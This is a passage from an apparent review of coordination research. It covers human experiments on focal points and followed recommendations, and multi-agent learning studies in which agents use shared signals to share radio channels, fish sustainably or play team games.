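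(48 × 47 + 16 × 15 + 11 × 10) / (75 × 74) = 2,606 / 5,550 = 0.47.

Random choice among three options would give 0.33, so these students did about 1.4 times as well as chance.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich then used better-known names. They also told a separate group to find the item that differed from the others, and paid them if they and a partner both found it. To stop people from matching on the first item in the list, the experimenters put the names on cards and had everyone shuffle their own set.

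| Options | Chose the city when trying to match | Chose the city when told to find the different item | Coordination index when trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% | 0.47 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 92% | 0.33 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 80% | 0.34 |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 74% | 94% | 0.58 |

Almost everyone could see that the city of Tianjin was the odd one out on the list. But most people who were trying to match each other's choices picked a president, and they split almost evenly between Lincoln and Washington. People trying to match did so 34 per cent of the time. If they had chosen as people did when told to find the different item, they would have matched 65 per cent of the time.

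Results were similar when people chose among photographs of three women and one man. When trying to match each other's choices, they picked the man 57 per cent of the time if all four people were unknown and 35 per cent if all four were celebrities. They picked an unknown man among three famous women only 25 per cent of the time, but a famous man among three unknown women 90 per cent of the time. So fame helps people match when only one option is famous, but when several are, fame does not single one out and distracts people from a better cue. Variable frame theory does not fully account for this, because it implies that players who notice there is only one man should choose him whoever the women are.

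People may have been choosing celebrities and great presidents because they liked them. Gneezy and Rottenstreich checked this in a pilot study with three airlines, American, United and jetBlue, which their participants mostly neither liked nor disliked. 82 per cent chose jetBlue when told to find the different one, but 20 per cent chose it when trying to match, while 40 per cent chose American and 40 per cent United. Liking may still matter elsewhere, but it is unlikely to explain why participants failed to match on jetBlue.

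### Conflicts of interest

In all these games the players cared only about matching. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that salient labels lost much of their effect when players' preferences differed even slightly. In one game, two players each chose the letter X or Y. When any match paid both of them $5, a large majority chose X. When a match on X instead paid player 1 $5 and player 2 $6, and a match on Y paid the reverse, most people in each role chose the letter that would pay them more, so player 1 tended to choose Y and player 2 X.

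The result changed again when the larger prize was $5.10 instead of $6. Most people in each role then chose the letter that would pay them *less*, and because both sides gave way, they still failed to match.

Level-k reasoning can explain the reversal. In this version of the theory, as Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) describe it in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, a level-0 player leans towards the option with the larger payoff for themselves, and follows the label only if the payoffs are equal. Suppose the lean is slight, so that a level-0 player 2 chooses X with probability 0.52. A level-1 player 1 can expect the following from each letter:

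| Larger prize | Average from X | Average from Y |
|---|---|---|
| $5.10 | 5 × 0.52 = $2.60 | 5.10 × 0.48 = $2.45 |
| $6 | 5 × 0.52 = $2.60 | 6 × 0.48 = $2.88 |

Player 1 therefore chooses the letter that pays player 2 more when the difference is ten cents, and the letter that pays player 1 more when it is a dollar. A level-1 player 2 reasons the same way with the letters reversed, so the two choose different letters in both games. The label doesn't affect this calculation, which starts from the unequal payoffs instead.

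Schelling's informal sample had done better with a larger conflict. In his game of heads and tails with prizes of $3 and $2, most people in both roles still chose heads, and a random pair from the two roles would match with probability

(16/22 × 15/22) + (6/22 × 7/22) = 0.58,

compared with about 0.75 when both players won the same prize.

Later experiments, which Rojo Arjona and colleagues review, have mostly tried to restore coordination by changing something about the payoffs. In 2013, Isoni and colleagues moved from matching games to bargaining. Each player claimed some of the valuable discs on a table, and the pair failed if both claimed the same disc. Conflict of interest reduced coordination here too, though less than in the games of Crawford and colleagues. Parravano and Poulsen varied the size of the stakes, and their results agreed with the earlier ones. Penczynski and colleagues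 split the payoffs to draw attention to what both players stood to gain by coordinating, which improved coordination but did not fully restore it. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information* (2019), Isoni and colleagues varied how much the players knew about the payoffs, which mostly had little effect.

Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng varied how much a label stood out. They showed pairs of people a pie with one red slice and the rest white, and both players had to choose the same slice. The pie had two, three, seven or eleven slices, and the red slice was more conspicuous when there were more white ones. One white slice could have different payoffs from the red slice, and any other white slices paid the same as the red one. The researchers rotated the pies at random so that players could not match by position. In the main experiment, 210 people at the University of East Anglia each saw pies of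 only one size. They played ten sets of payoffs four times each and did not learn their results until the end.

The table gives the probability that two randomly chosen players would match for five of the ten sets of payoffs. The first payoff in each pair goes to player 1 and the second to player 2.

| Red slice pays | Exception pays | 2 slices | 3 slices | 7 slices | 11 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
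| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 10.1, 10 | 10, 10.1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 15, 6 | 6, 15 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 18, 12 | 10, 11 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With two slices and a payoff difference of only 0.1, people matched half the time, about as often as by chance, which agrees with Crawford and colleagues. But with eleven slices they matched 61 per cent of the time, and 57 per cent even when the conflict was large, with payoffs of 15 and 6. With those payoffs, the share of people choosing the red slice rose from 54 per cent with two slices to 72 per cent with eleven. A conspicuous label can therefore still help people coordinate when their interests conflict, although it helps more when they don't.

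The number of white slices may matter less than these figures suggest. Across the games in the first three rows and two similar ones, people chose red significantly more often with three, seven or eleven slices than with two, but the differences among the three larger pies were not significant. Part of the improvement probably comes from red being the odd one out, which it is with three or more slices but not with two.

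Making the red slice more conspicuous could also mislead people. In the fourth row, both players prefer to match on the exception, where each gets 11, than on red, where each gets 10. With two slices, 96 per cent of choices went to the exception. With eleven slices, the exception was one of ten white slices, and players could recognise it only by reading the numbers. The share choosing red rose from 4 to 27 per cent, and the chance of a match fell from 0.93 to 0.59. The average payoff fell from about 10 to about 6.5, mainly because players who followed the colour failed to match those who followed the payoffs.

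The effect of extra slices in the last row is harder to explain. The red slice has the larger total payoff there, so colour and efficiency favour the same choice, yet the share choosing red fell from 85 per cent with two slices to 72 per cent with eleven. Rojo Arjona and colleagues call the result puzzling and speculate that the more equal division on the exception also became more attractive as the number of slices grew.

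### Following recommendations

A recommendation can favour each player in turn, unlike a fixed label. Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people follow recommendations. They had 192 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, play their version of Chicken, with payoffs of 9, 3 and 7, in sessions of twelve.

Participants played 40 rounds with changing partners. In 20 of the rounds, the computer gave each player a private recommendation. Before these rounds, the experimenters announced how often each combination of recommendations would occur. They told participants that following the recommendations was optional, and did not suggest that doing so might benefit them.

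Each person saw one of four kinds of recommendation. Three were the correlated equilibria already compared for this game, in which exactly one driver insists, both sometimes yield, or both sometimes insist. In the fourth, the computer recommended that both yield eight times in ten. This would have been the most profitable if everyone had obeyed, but it is not an equilibrium, because a driver told to yield does better by insisting. The chance that the other driver was also told to yield is 8/9. If the other driver obeys, insisting earns 9 × 8/9 = 8 on average, while yielding earns 7 × 8/9 + 3 × 1/9 = 6.56.

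The table compares how often people followed the recommendations with how often their choices would have matched the recommendations by chance if they had ignored them and randomized independently, as in equilibrium.

| Recommendations | Average payoff if all follow | How often people followed | Agreement by accident | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one insists | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
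| Both sometimes yield, never both insist | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Both sometimes insist, never both yield | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Both usually yield | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

People mostly followed recommendations that were stable and profitable and largely disregarded the others, but they gained little from doing so. Their payoffs averaged 5.39 without recommendations, and the actual payoffs under the four kinds of recommendation did not differ significantly. Following 73 per cent of the time was not enough because both players had to follow, and under the most profitable of the three equilibria, both members of a pair did so in only 53 per cent of cases.

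Duffy and Feltovich knew of no earlier experiment with a correlated equilibrium that makes people worse off. Their participants mostly avoided this outcome, averaging 5.18 instead of the 4.80 they would have got by following the recommendations. The recommendations still had some effect. In the last five rounds with them, players who were told to insist did so 53 per cent of the time, significantly more than the 40 per cent expected from independent mixing. Participants could also see the danger fairly easily, because the experimenters had announced how often the recommendations would lead to a crash.

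People who doubt a recommendation may distrust the advice itself or doubt that their partner will follow it. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, separated the two by replacing some of the partners with robots. In their version of Chicken, if one driver insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 48 and the other gets 9. Both get 39 if both yield, and 3 if both insist. The computer recommended that only the first driver insist (probability 0.375), that only the second insist (0.375), or that both yield (0.25). If everyone followed the recommendations, each player would average 31.1, compared with 20.4 if they randomized independently.

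People playing with other people followed the recommendations about 80 per cent of the time, according to Duffy and Feltovich, and earned well over 20.4 but less than 31.1. Cason and Sharma emphasise that players were reluctant to follow certain recommendations. The payoffs may explain why. A driver who hears "yield" can infer that the other has heard "insist" with probability 0.6. If the other is certain to obey, yielding averages 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 39 = 21, and insisting averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 48 = 21 as well. So even a driver who trusts the partner completely gains nothing by obeying, and a little doubt can make insisting the better choice. If the partner obeys four times in five whatever the advice, insisting averages 22.8 and yielding 22.2.

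When people were paired with robots that always followed their recommendations, the people followed theirs too, and the correlated equilibrium emerged. They might have been more willing to follow them because a robot's earnings benefit nobody, so Cason and Sharma ran another version in which other participants received the robots' earnings, and people still followed their recommendations. Cason and Sharma conclude that players with human partners did not always follow theirs because they were uncertain about what each expected the other to do, not because of their feelings about the other's payoff.

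### A few rounds and millions of rounds

Players in the pie game and the lists of names have little chance to learn, because they do not find out what their partners did. Gneezy and Rottenstreich added feedback in an experiment that used the names of three film actors, Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver. In a preliminary test, 84 of 100 people identified Driver as the different one. Then 152 people in twelve groups played seven rounds in which they tried to choose the same name as their partner. Partners changed every round, and after each round everyone saw how the whole group had chosen.

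In the median group, the matching rate rose from 37 per cent in the first round to 85 per cent in the last. But the share choosing Driver fell from 22 to 13 per cent. People switched to whichever actor had happened to be the most popular in their group, rather than discovering that Driver was the odd one out and using that. A group with an early majority for Lawrence therefore typically ended up on Lawrence. Similarly, artificial agents trained on the game of coloured cards can settle on green in one run and purple in another. Players met only members of their own group, so their high scores are more comparable to self-play scores than to cross-play scores.

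Another 114 people saw a different list in each of the first six rounds, every one with an odd item among prominent names, such as Honda, Toyota and the Pacific Ocean. They saw the list of actors only in the seventh round, when the median group matched 34 per cent of the time, no better than groups that were new to the task. Slightly more people chose Driver than in the first round of the other treatment (30 per cent compared with 22), a marginally significant difference. People had learned what to do with a particular list much better than they had learned a rule they could apply to a new one.

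People sometimes carry a rule over from one set of pictures to the next. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe an experiment by Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui in which people kept the same partner while the pictures changed each round. After each round, they learned which picture their partner had chosen. Many pairs came to match more often than chance, and the pictures they matched on differed markedly from pair to pair. Keeping the same partner may have made it easier to develop a shared rule, though that rule would be of little use with someone from another pair.

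Rojo Arjona and colleagues found that people could transfer a cue without feedback. In a second experiment, 98 people saw pies of all four sizes. When the pie had two slices and the payoffs were 10.1 and 10, they chose red 85 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people who saw only pies with two slices. Choices in the two experiments were similar at first, and the difference for the smaller pies widened during the session. The researchers suggest that people recognised the use of the red slice in the large pies and then applied the idea to the small ones. These participants had an easier task than the people with the changing lists, because the cue was always the colour red.

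These experiments are more clearly relevant to agents that meet for the first time than to agents that train together. A person in a one-shot game has never dealt with their partner before, but has long experience of other people and has heard of Paris and Lincoln. A reinforcement learner that starts from random behaviour has no such background unless its designers supply one. It would be unsurprising if the learner failed to use a label at first, and people's success with that label would not show that the learner could use it too.

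Twenty rounds also can't show how people or agents would respond to a signal over millions of rounds. With that much practice, an agent might learn to obey a useful recommendation far more often than 73 per cent of the time. It would also have many more chances to learn when disobeying brings a higher payoff. When participants in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment received the unstable advice that both should usually yield, they followed it 60 per cent of the time over all twenty rounds, but only 51 per cent of the time in the last five.

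Without recommendations, some groups began to use the players' roles as a cue. In six of the sixteen sessions, play leaned towards the outcome in which player 1 yields and player 2 insists, and in three it leaned the other way. Researchers cannot erase what the twelve people in a session have learned and run it again to see whether play would lean the same way. But they can train artificial agents repeatedly from many different starting points and then pair agents from separate runs.

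## Training agents with an arbitrary shared signal

An arbitrary signal, such as a number that cycles or a random draw at the start of each game, helps artificial agents only if they learn to act differently depending on its value. Agents using some simple learning rules provably learn to do this, while the evidence for neural networks comes from simulations.

### Sharing radio channels

If two radios transmit on the same channel at the same time, both transmissions fail. Suppose each radio earns 1 for transmitting alone, earns 0 for staying quiet, and loses 1 in wasted energy if they collide. In the efficient equilibria, one radio always transmits and the other never does. If the radios choose independently, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is for each to transmit at random half the time, and both earn 0 on average.

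Cigler and Faltings (2013), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, devised a rule that lets identical agents share channels efficiently and more or less fairly. In every round, all the agents see the same whole number, drawn at random from K possible values. It could come from a clock or from the decimal part of a share price. Each agent keeps a table with one entry for each value, and each entry contains either a channel or a 0, which means "stay quiet". The rule has four steps:

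1. At the start, the agent fills every entry with a randomly chosen channel.
2. When a number appears, the agent looks up its entry. If the entry is a channel, the agent transmits on it. If the entry is 0, the agent listens to a randomly chosen channel.
3. An agent whose transmission succeeds keeps the entry. An agent whose transmission collides changes the entry to 0 with probability *p*, and otherwise keeps it.
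4. An agent that was listening and found its channel free writes that channel into the entry. If the channel was busy, the entry stays at 0.

With two agents, one channel and *p* = 1/2, both agents transmit the first time the number 7 appears, and they collide. With probability 1/2, exactly one of them backs off. With probability 1/4 neither does, and they collide again at the next 7. With probability 1/4 both do, so they both find the channel free at the next 7 and start again. Once one agent has transmitted alone on a 7, it transmits at every later 7, and the other finds the channel busy and stays quiet. The agents settle separately who transmits on an 8, and it may be the other agent.

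For N agents and C channels, with at least as many agents as channels, Cigler and Faltings prove that the expected number of rounds before every entry settles is at most of the order of

(K log K + 2K) × C/(1 − p) × [C + (log N)/p].

The time depends on the number of agents only through its logarithm, because each collision removes a fraction *p* of the remaining contenders on average. In simulations with 64 agents and 32 channels, the time grew roughly in proportion to K.

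When the tables have settled, every channel carries exactly one transmission in every round, whatever number appears. This would be true even if K were 1. The signal's contribution is fairness, since an agent that loses on one number may win on another. Cigler and Faltings measure this with the Jain index, which is 1 if all the agents get equal access and 1/N if one agent gets everything. For their rule it comes to

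J = CK / (CK + N − C).

With ten agents and one channel, the index is 0.10 for a single signal value, 0.53 for ten values and 0.91 for ninety. Cigler and Faltings also ran two general-purpose learning algorithms without the signal. Both settled on a fixed set of transmitters and permanently excluded the other agents.

The rule still works when the signal is fairly noisy. In a test with 32 agents, each agent sometimes saw a random number instead of the true one. Throughput, the share of channel slots that carry a successful transmission, dropped only when about one observation in ten was false. It was more sensitive to errors about whether a transmission had succeeded, dropping when about one report in a hundred was wrong. Another group had already used the rule in a real wireless network, with the data packets themselves as the signal. The devices achieved two to three times the throughput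 of slotted ALOHA, an older scheme in which devices transmit at random.

The proof assumes that every agent follows the rule. An agent that never backed off would take the channel on every number, because the others would do better to stay quiet than to keep colliding with it. Cigler and Faltings acknowledge this and consider selfish agents in separate work, where using a channel subtracts from an agent's payoff.

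### Finding the most profitable rule

All the allocations that the channel rule can reach are equally efficient, but in other games some equilibria yield higher payoffs than others. *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (Borowski, Marden and Shamma, 2015) gives a rule that finds the best one, even though each agent knows only its own past actions and payoffs and a random number between 0 and 1 that everyone sees. A strategy divides that range into equal intervals and assigns an action to each.

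The agents repeat a long cycle with three phases. In the evaluation phase, each agent plays its current strategy and records its average payoff. In the trial phase, it may test another strategy. In the acceptance phase, it adopts the new strategy or returns to the old one, and measures its payoff again.

An agent's behavior depends on whether it is labeled "content" or "discontent". A content agent nearly always repeats its strategy. Occasionally it tries a single fixed action, which it adopts only if its payoff clearly rises. If its payoff falls even though it has changed nothing, it becomes discontent. A discontent agent picks strategies at random. After each cycle, it becomes content again with probability ε^(1 − u), where *u* is its average payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is a small number that sets how much the agents experiment.

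This last formula makes agents more likely to settle when their payoffs are high. With ε = 0.01, a discontent agent that averages 0.8 becomes content about 40 per cent of the time, and one that averages 0.5 does so 10 per cent of the time. Two discontent agents both become content with probability 0.16 if each averages 0.8, and 0.01 if each averages 0.5. Multiplying the agents' probabilities adds their payoffs in the exponent, so the group is most likely to settle where the total payoff is largest.

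Borowski and colleagues prove that if ε is small enough and the agents' strategies can express a coarse correlated equilibrium, then at any sufficiently late time the agents will very probably be playing the one with the highest total payoff. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and always take the same action. This is a weaker condition than an ordinary correlated equilibrium requires. The proof also assumes that the agents cannot be split into groups whose actions don't affect each other's payoffs.

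They tried the rule on a game with two players and three actions each. In the best equilibrium, the players use the signal to switch between two outcomes, one with payoffs of 0.85 and 0.75 and the other with those payoffs swapped. The table shows the share of the simulation's second half that the players spent in this equilibrium.

| Experimentation rate ε | Time in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|
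| 0.15 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 16% |
| 0.015 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 87% |

Learning with this guarantee is slow. The formula for phase length implies that two agents with this simulation's settings would play more than 18,000 rounds per phase, and Borowski and colleagues did not go below 0.01 because learning slows so much. The rule shows that agents with very little information can find the best use of a signal, but few designers would want to use it for training.

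*Learning Correlated Equilibria*, by Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy, focuses on whether simple simulated players learn to follow recommendations as people do. Each player holds 180 strategies, each consisting of a probability of following the recommendation and the actions to take in odd and even rounds when not following it. Every two rounds, the player calculates what each strategy would have earned against the partner's last two moves. It then draws strategies in random pairs, keeps the better of each pair, and makes small random changes to a few.

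One of their games resembles the restaurant game with conflicting tastes. Each player gets 9 for meeting at their own favourite and 3 for meeting at the other's, and a coin flip decides which place the computer recommends to both. Suppose it recommended player 1's favourite in one round and player 2's in the next, and player 2 obeyed both times. Player 1 would have earned a total of 12 by always obeying, but only 9 by always choosing their own favourite. Strategies that obey more often therefore spread, as long as the partner is obeying too.

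Arifovic and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each experimental treatment and compared them with data from people, including those who received recommendations in Duffy and Feltovich's game of Chicken. Unlike the human subjects, the simulated players were not told how often each recommendation would occur. The simulated players learned the correlated equilibria, and their behaviour approximated that of the human subjects well.

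### A fishery with a calendar

None of these rules would help much when an agent must choose from a continuous range of actions and the consequences build up over time, as in the simulated fishery of Danassis and colleagues.

Let *s* be the stock of fish and S the level at which the stock would settle if nobody fished. At each step, every boat chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and E is the sum of their efforts. The total catch is

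H = E × s / (2S),

unless this exceeds the stock, in which case the boats catch everything. The fish that remain, *x* = *s* − H, then grow to

next stock = x × e^(r(1 − x/S)),

where the growth rate *r* is 1 in the main experiments. The boats divide the catch in proportion to their effort, and each boat's reward is the amount it catches.

With four boats, S = 1.58 and an unfished stock, the boats could catch 4 × 1/2 = 2 units at full effort. That is more than the stock holds, so the fish are gone after one step. At 40 per cent effort each, the boats catch 0.8 and leave 0.78, which grows back to 1.30. Two boats fishing at 80 per cent effort while the other two stay in harbour have the same effect. The stock and the total catch depend only on total effort, so taking turns is no better for the fish than steady, moderate fishing by everyone. Turn-taking can still help if it is easier to learn,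 or if the boats use the signal to vary their total effort over time.

Danassis and colleagues varied the scarcity of fish with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1 is the threshold for the stock to survive if every boat always fishes at full effort. Below about 0.63, the boats empty the fishery in a single step if they all fish at full effort. The four-boat example uses a multiplier of 0.5.

Each boat has its own small neural network, which receives the boat's effort and reward from the previous step and the current value of the signal. It does not observe the stock, the number of boats or what the other boats do. The signal is a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1. With four values, the 1 moves one place at each step and returns to the beginning after the fourth. The 1 starts in a random place in each episode, so the boats cannot link a value to the first day of fishing. In the control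 condition, the signal has only one value, so that input is always 1 and carries no information.

The fleets had between 2 and 64 boats, and in most comparisons the signal had as many values as there were boats. The researchers trained each fleet for up to 5,000 episodes of at most 500 steps, using the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm, and repeated every run eight times.

With the signal, the total catch rose by 258 per cent on average and by as much as 3,306 per cent. The range of scarcity over which the fish lasted all 500 steps widened by 46 per cent on average. When fish were scarce, training took 13 per cent fewer episodes. The table gives some individual results.

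| Boats | Multiplier | Total catch, no signal | Total catch, signal | Steps the fish lasted, no signal | Steps the fish lasted, signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 122 | 112 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 179 | 187 | 463 | 500 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 5 | 160 | 11 | 491 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 175 | 216 | 500 | 500 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1,046 | 1,051 | 500 | 500 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 62 | 80 | 22 | 67 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 101 | 1,517 | 53 | 500 |

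The signal increased the catch most where it prevented a collapse, because fleets without it destroyed the fishery almost at once and caught very little. In other settings, the gain was usually modest. The average gain of 258 per cent covers 44 combinations of scarcity and fleet size, from 8 boats upwards, but four of them account for about three-quarters of it. The median gain is about 19 per cent. With two boats and a multiplier of 0.5, the total catch was significantly lower with the signal.

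### What the boats learned

In one run with four boats and four signal values, boats 1 and 3 learned to fish on the first and third values, and boats 2 and 4 on the second and fourth. In fleets of the same size without a signal, all the boats fished at every step, at about 40 per cent effort. The contrast was similar in larger fleets. With eight boats, a multiplier of 0.5 and no signal, an average of 6.8 boats fished at moderate effort at each step. With the signal, an average of 3.7 boats were nearly idle and 3.3 fished at close to full effort.

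When two boats had a signal with three values, they took turns fishing on the first two and both rested on the third. Resting lets the stock recover, which raises the later catch per unit of effort. It also resembles the best possible policy, since Danassis and colleagues prove that a single owner who could see the stock would switch between full effort and none.

More signal values leave more room for such patterns. With 32 boats and moderate scarcity, the average improvement in the total catch rose with the number of values:

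| Signal values | Improvement in total catch |
|---|---|
| 16 | 263% |
| 23 | 255% |
| 32 | 341% |
| 41 | 416% |
| 48 | 474% |

The fleet does not need to know its own size to benefit, and the number of values need not divide evenly among the boats.

To measure how far the boats' actions depended on the signal, the researchers estimated the mutual information between the two. For signal values *g* and levels of effort *a*, this is

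I = Σ p(a, g) × log [p(a, g) / (p(a) p(g))].

The measure is zero if a boat behaves the same way whatever the signal. It is log 2, or 0.69 in natural logarithms, if a boat always fishes at full effort on half of the signal values and stays in harbour on the rest. The researchers generated 100 random situations for each boat, combined each with every signal value, and sampled the boat's actions.

In fleets of eight, boats relied on the signal most when the problem was hard but solvable. The measure was 0.04 when fish were so scarce that no fleet survived, 1.01 at a multiplier of 0.4, and 0.10 at 1.2. Fleets of 64 fit this pattern less well, as their reliance stayed at around 0.3 even when fish were abundant.

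Fleets can develop a clear convention around the signal even when they could do almost as well without one. Fleets of four relied on the signal most at a multiplier of 0.5, where they scored 0.91. The run in which the boats fished in pairs on alternate days also used this multiplier. Yet the fleets' total catch was only 4 per cent higher than without the signal, and the difference was not statistically significant.

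When fish were abundant, the signal made little difference to the catch, and the boats took 14 per cent longer to train with it. For 64 boats and a faster-growing stock, the catch at a multiplier of 1.2 was 7 per cent lower with the signal than without. No fleet trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another common algorithm for continuous actions, learned to fish sustainably in any setting, with or without the signal. Danassis and colleagues suspect that PPO succeeded because it limits how much a policy can change in one update, so a single bad update is less likely to wreck the fishery.

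Comparing the signal with a constant does not show how much of the gain comes from sharing the signal, because a repeating signal also gives each boat a clock, which these networks otherwise lack. A boat with a private clock could learn to fish on some days and rest on others, though it could not tell whether the other boats were fishing. Giving each boat its own clock, started at a different point, would show how much sharing matters.

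### Making agents use the signal

Boats in the fishery don't have to use the signal, and a network can learn to ignore an uninformative input. *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) adds a training objective to prevent this. The method, called Signal Instructed Coordination, applies to teams whose members all receive the same reward.

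Chen and colleagues first show that a team without a shared signal cannot produce some joint behaviours. Suppose two cars approach a junction, and the first should go while the second stops half the time, and the reverse the other half. If the first car goes with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, independently, this requires p(1 − q) = 1/2 and (1 − p)q = 1/2. Subtracting gives p = q, so p(1 − p) would have to equal 1/2, but it is never more than 1/4. With a shared signal that has two equally likely values, the first car can go on one value and stop on the other, while the second does the reverse. Chen and colleagues prove that agents who each take one definite action for every signal value can reproduce any joint behaviour a central controller could produce, if the signal has enough values with the right probabilities.

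At the start of each episode, the method draws a list of random numbers *z* from a normal distribution and gives the same list to every agent. During training, an extra network predicts *z* from the state of the game and the agents' actions. If the agents ignore *z*, their actions contain no information about it and the prediction fails. The method penalises this failure, which encourages the agents to behave differently when *z* is different.

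In symbols, the quantity to increase is the mutual information between the signal and the team's joint action **a** in state *s*:

I(z; **a** | s) = H(z) − H(z | s, **a**).

H(z) is the uncertainty about the signal beforehand, which is fixed, and H(z | s, **a**) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who has seen the state and the actions. The second term is hard to calculate, so the extra network supplies an estimate U(z | s, **a**) of how likely each signal is. No estimate can do better on average than the true probabilities, which means that

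I(z; **a** | s) ≥ H(z) + E[log U(z | s, **a**)].

Training therefore minimises the loss L = −E[log U(z | s, **a**)] while it increases the reward. The combined objective is to maximise

E[Q(**o**, **a** | z)] − αL,

where Q is the estimated future reward given the agents' observations **o**, and α sets the weight of the extra term.

When agents sample their actions from learned probabilities, gradients cannot easily pass back through the random choice, so the extra network reads the last hidden layer of each agent's network instead of the action. This is a weakness in the implementation, because an agent could in principle keep a copy of the shared signal in that layer without letting it affect what it does.

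The method worked as intended in a small game based on rock-paper-scissors. Each of a team's two members chooses Access or Yield. Three of the four combinations stand for rock, paper and scissors, and a team should never play the fourth, in which both choose Access. Members who choose independently cannot play the first three equally often and avoid the fourth, because if each sometimes chooses Access, both will sometimes choose it at once. After training with the signal, a team responded to 5,000 random signals by playing the three useful combinations almost equally often. In a four-round version, teams with the signal beat teams whose members acted independently.

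The evidence from a more complex game is weaker. In a simulated chase, slow predators try to collide with faster prey. The table gives the scores of predators trained with MADDPG, a standard algorithm for teams, against prey trained with the same algorithm but without a signal. The ± figures show the spread over ten runs.

| Predators | 2 against 2 | 4 against 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 3.07 ± 0.65 | 41.3 ± 3.9 |
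| Signal, no mutual-information term | 3.14 ± 0.56 | 39.6 ± 6.6 |
| Signal and mutual-information term | 3.32 ± 0.47 | 42.2 ± 4.7 |

Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as significant and stable, but it is smaller than the spread of the results. With a different base algorithm, COMA, predators with the signal scored lower than those without it against two of the four types of prey in the smaller game. The ordering in the table still suggests that the extra term helps and that a signal alone may not.

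### Teams that face an opponent

A team with an opponent has to be unpredictable as well as coordinated, so it can't keep using one fixed plan as the fleet in the fishery could with its calendar. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* illustrates this with a game in which two teammates and an opponent each choose left or right, and the team wins a prize only if both teammates match the opponent. If the teammates always chose left, the opponent would always choose right. If each teammate tosses a private coin, they both match the opponent a quarter of the time. Sharing a coin that the opponent cannot see raises this to half the time, which doubles their average winnings.

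A fair coin is no longer the best signal if the prizes differ. Suppose matching on left pays the team 100 and matching on right pays 50. The team should then choose left one time in three, which gives it an average of 33.3 whatever the opponent chooses. With a fair coin, the opponent could hold the team to an average of 25 by always choosing right. Teammates who choose independently can guarantee an average of only about 17. The team therefore has to learn both how often each signal should occur and how to respond to it.

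SIMS, the method in this study, trains teammates in two stages. They first practise in an easier version of the game, where they can see one another's actions. The program stores their play and deletes the information they would not have in the real game. It then trains networks to imitate the stored play using a shared signal, while adjusting the probability of each signal value. In the game with unequal prizes, one version of SIMS came close to the best possible result, while three other methods fell short. One of the three, MADDPG with Signal Instructed Coordination, had a shared signal and a penalty for ignoring it, so those two features were not enough in this game.

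SIMS was unstable when it learned from practice games played by a different algorithm. In a separate test, two guards had to reach the same one of four sites before an attacker chose a target. With SIMS, the guards learned to go to the same site as each other for each of four signal values.

In the earlier *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Celli, Bongo and colleagues kept all signal values equally likely. They tried instead to give the values a common meaning by having the agents share the part of the network that translates the signal into a policy. They report near-optimal play and say that this sharing was fundamental to giving the signals a common meaning. A designer can do this for teammates who train together, but not for agents that different developers build separately.

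### Newcomers and separate runs

All these studies score agents with the partners they trained with. Chen and colleagues matched predators from one method against prey from another, but kept every team together. The eight fishery runs for each setting produced eight separate fleets, and no boat fished with another fleet. These self-play scores show only that agents who learn together can give an arbitrary signal a meaning and sometimes gain a great deal from it.

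Cigler and Faltings came closest to testing new partners, though their newcomers kept learning after they arrived. A quarter of the agents began together, and the rest joined one at a time, each after the others had settled. With a single channel, when newcomers started by transmitting on every number, the last quarter to arrive ended up with about 4.5 times the throughput of the first quarter. When newcomers instead started on only a small share of the numbers, based on how many agents were already there, the last quarter got about a fifth as much as the first. The group could absorb new members and still use the channel fully.

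Frequent turnover did more damage in another test, where each agent had a small chance each round of losing everything it had learned and starting again by transmitting on every signal value. With 32 agents, one channel and 160 signal values, a chance of one in 10,000 was enough to reduce throughput to about the level of random transmission. With 32 signal values, the group could withstand roughly ten times as many restarts. More signal values make the allocation fairer, but they also mean that each new agent causes more disruption and has more to relearn.

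Agents that have stopped learning cannot fix a mismatch this way. If boats 1 and 3 from a fleet that fishes in pairs joined boats 2 and 4 from a fleet with the opposite calendar, all four would go out on the same day. At full effort, with a multiplier of 0.5, they would empty an unfished stock in one step.

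## Visible rules and environmental cues in social dilemmas

Unlike the signal in the fishery, whose meaning the boats had to invent, a posted rule already has a meaning for anyone who can read it. A learner that starts from random behaviour cannot read, so it has to discover what the rule refers to and whether anything depends on the rule. In a social dilemma, the learner also has a reason to leave the work to others, so it may know the right action and still not take it.

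### A game about planting berries

Allelopathic Harvest is a simulated world in which players walk around a map, eat ripe berries and recolour unripe ones. In the version in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), there are sixteen players and three colours of berry. At each step an unripe berry ripens with probability

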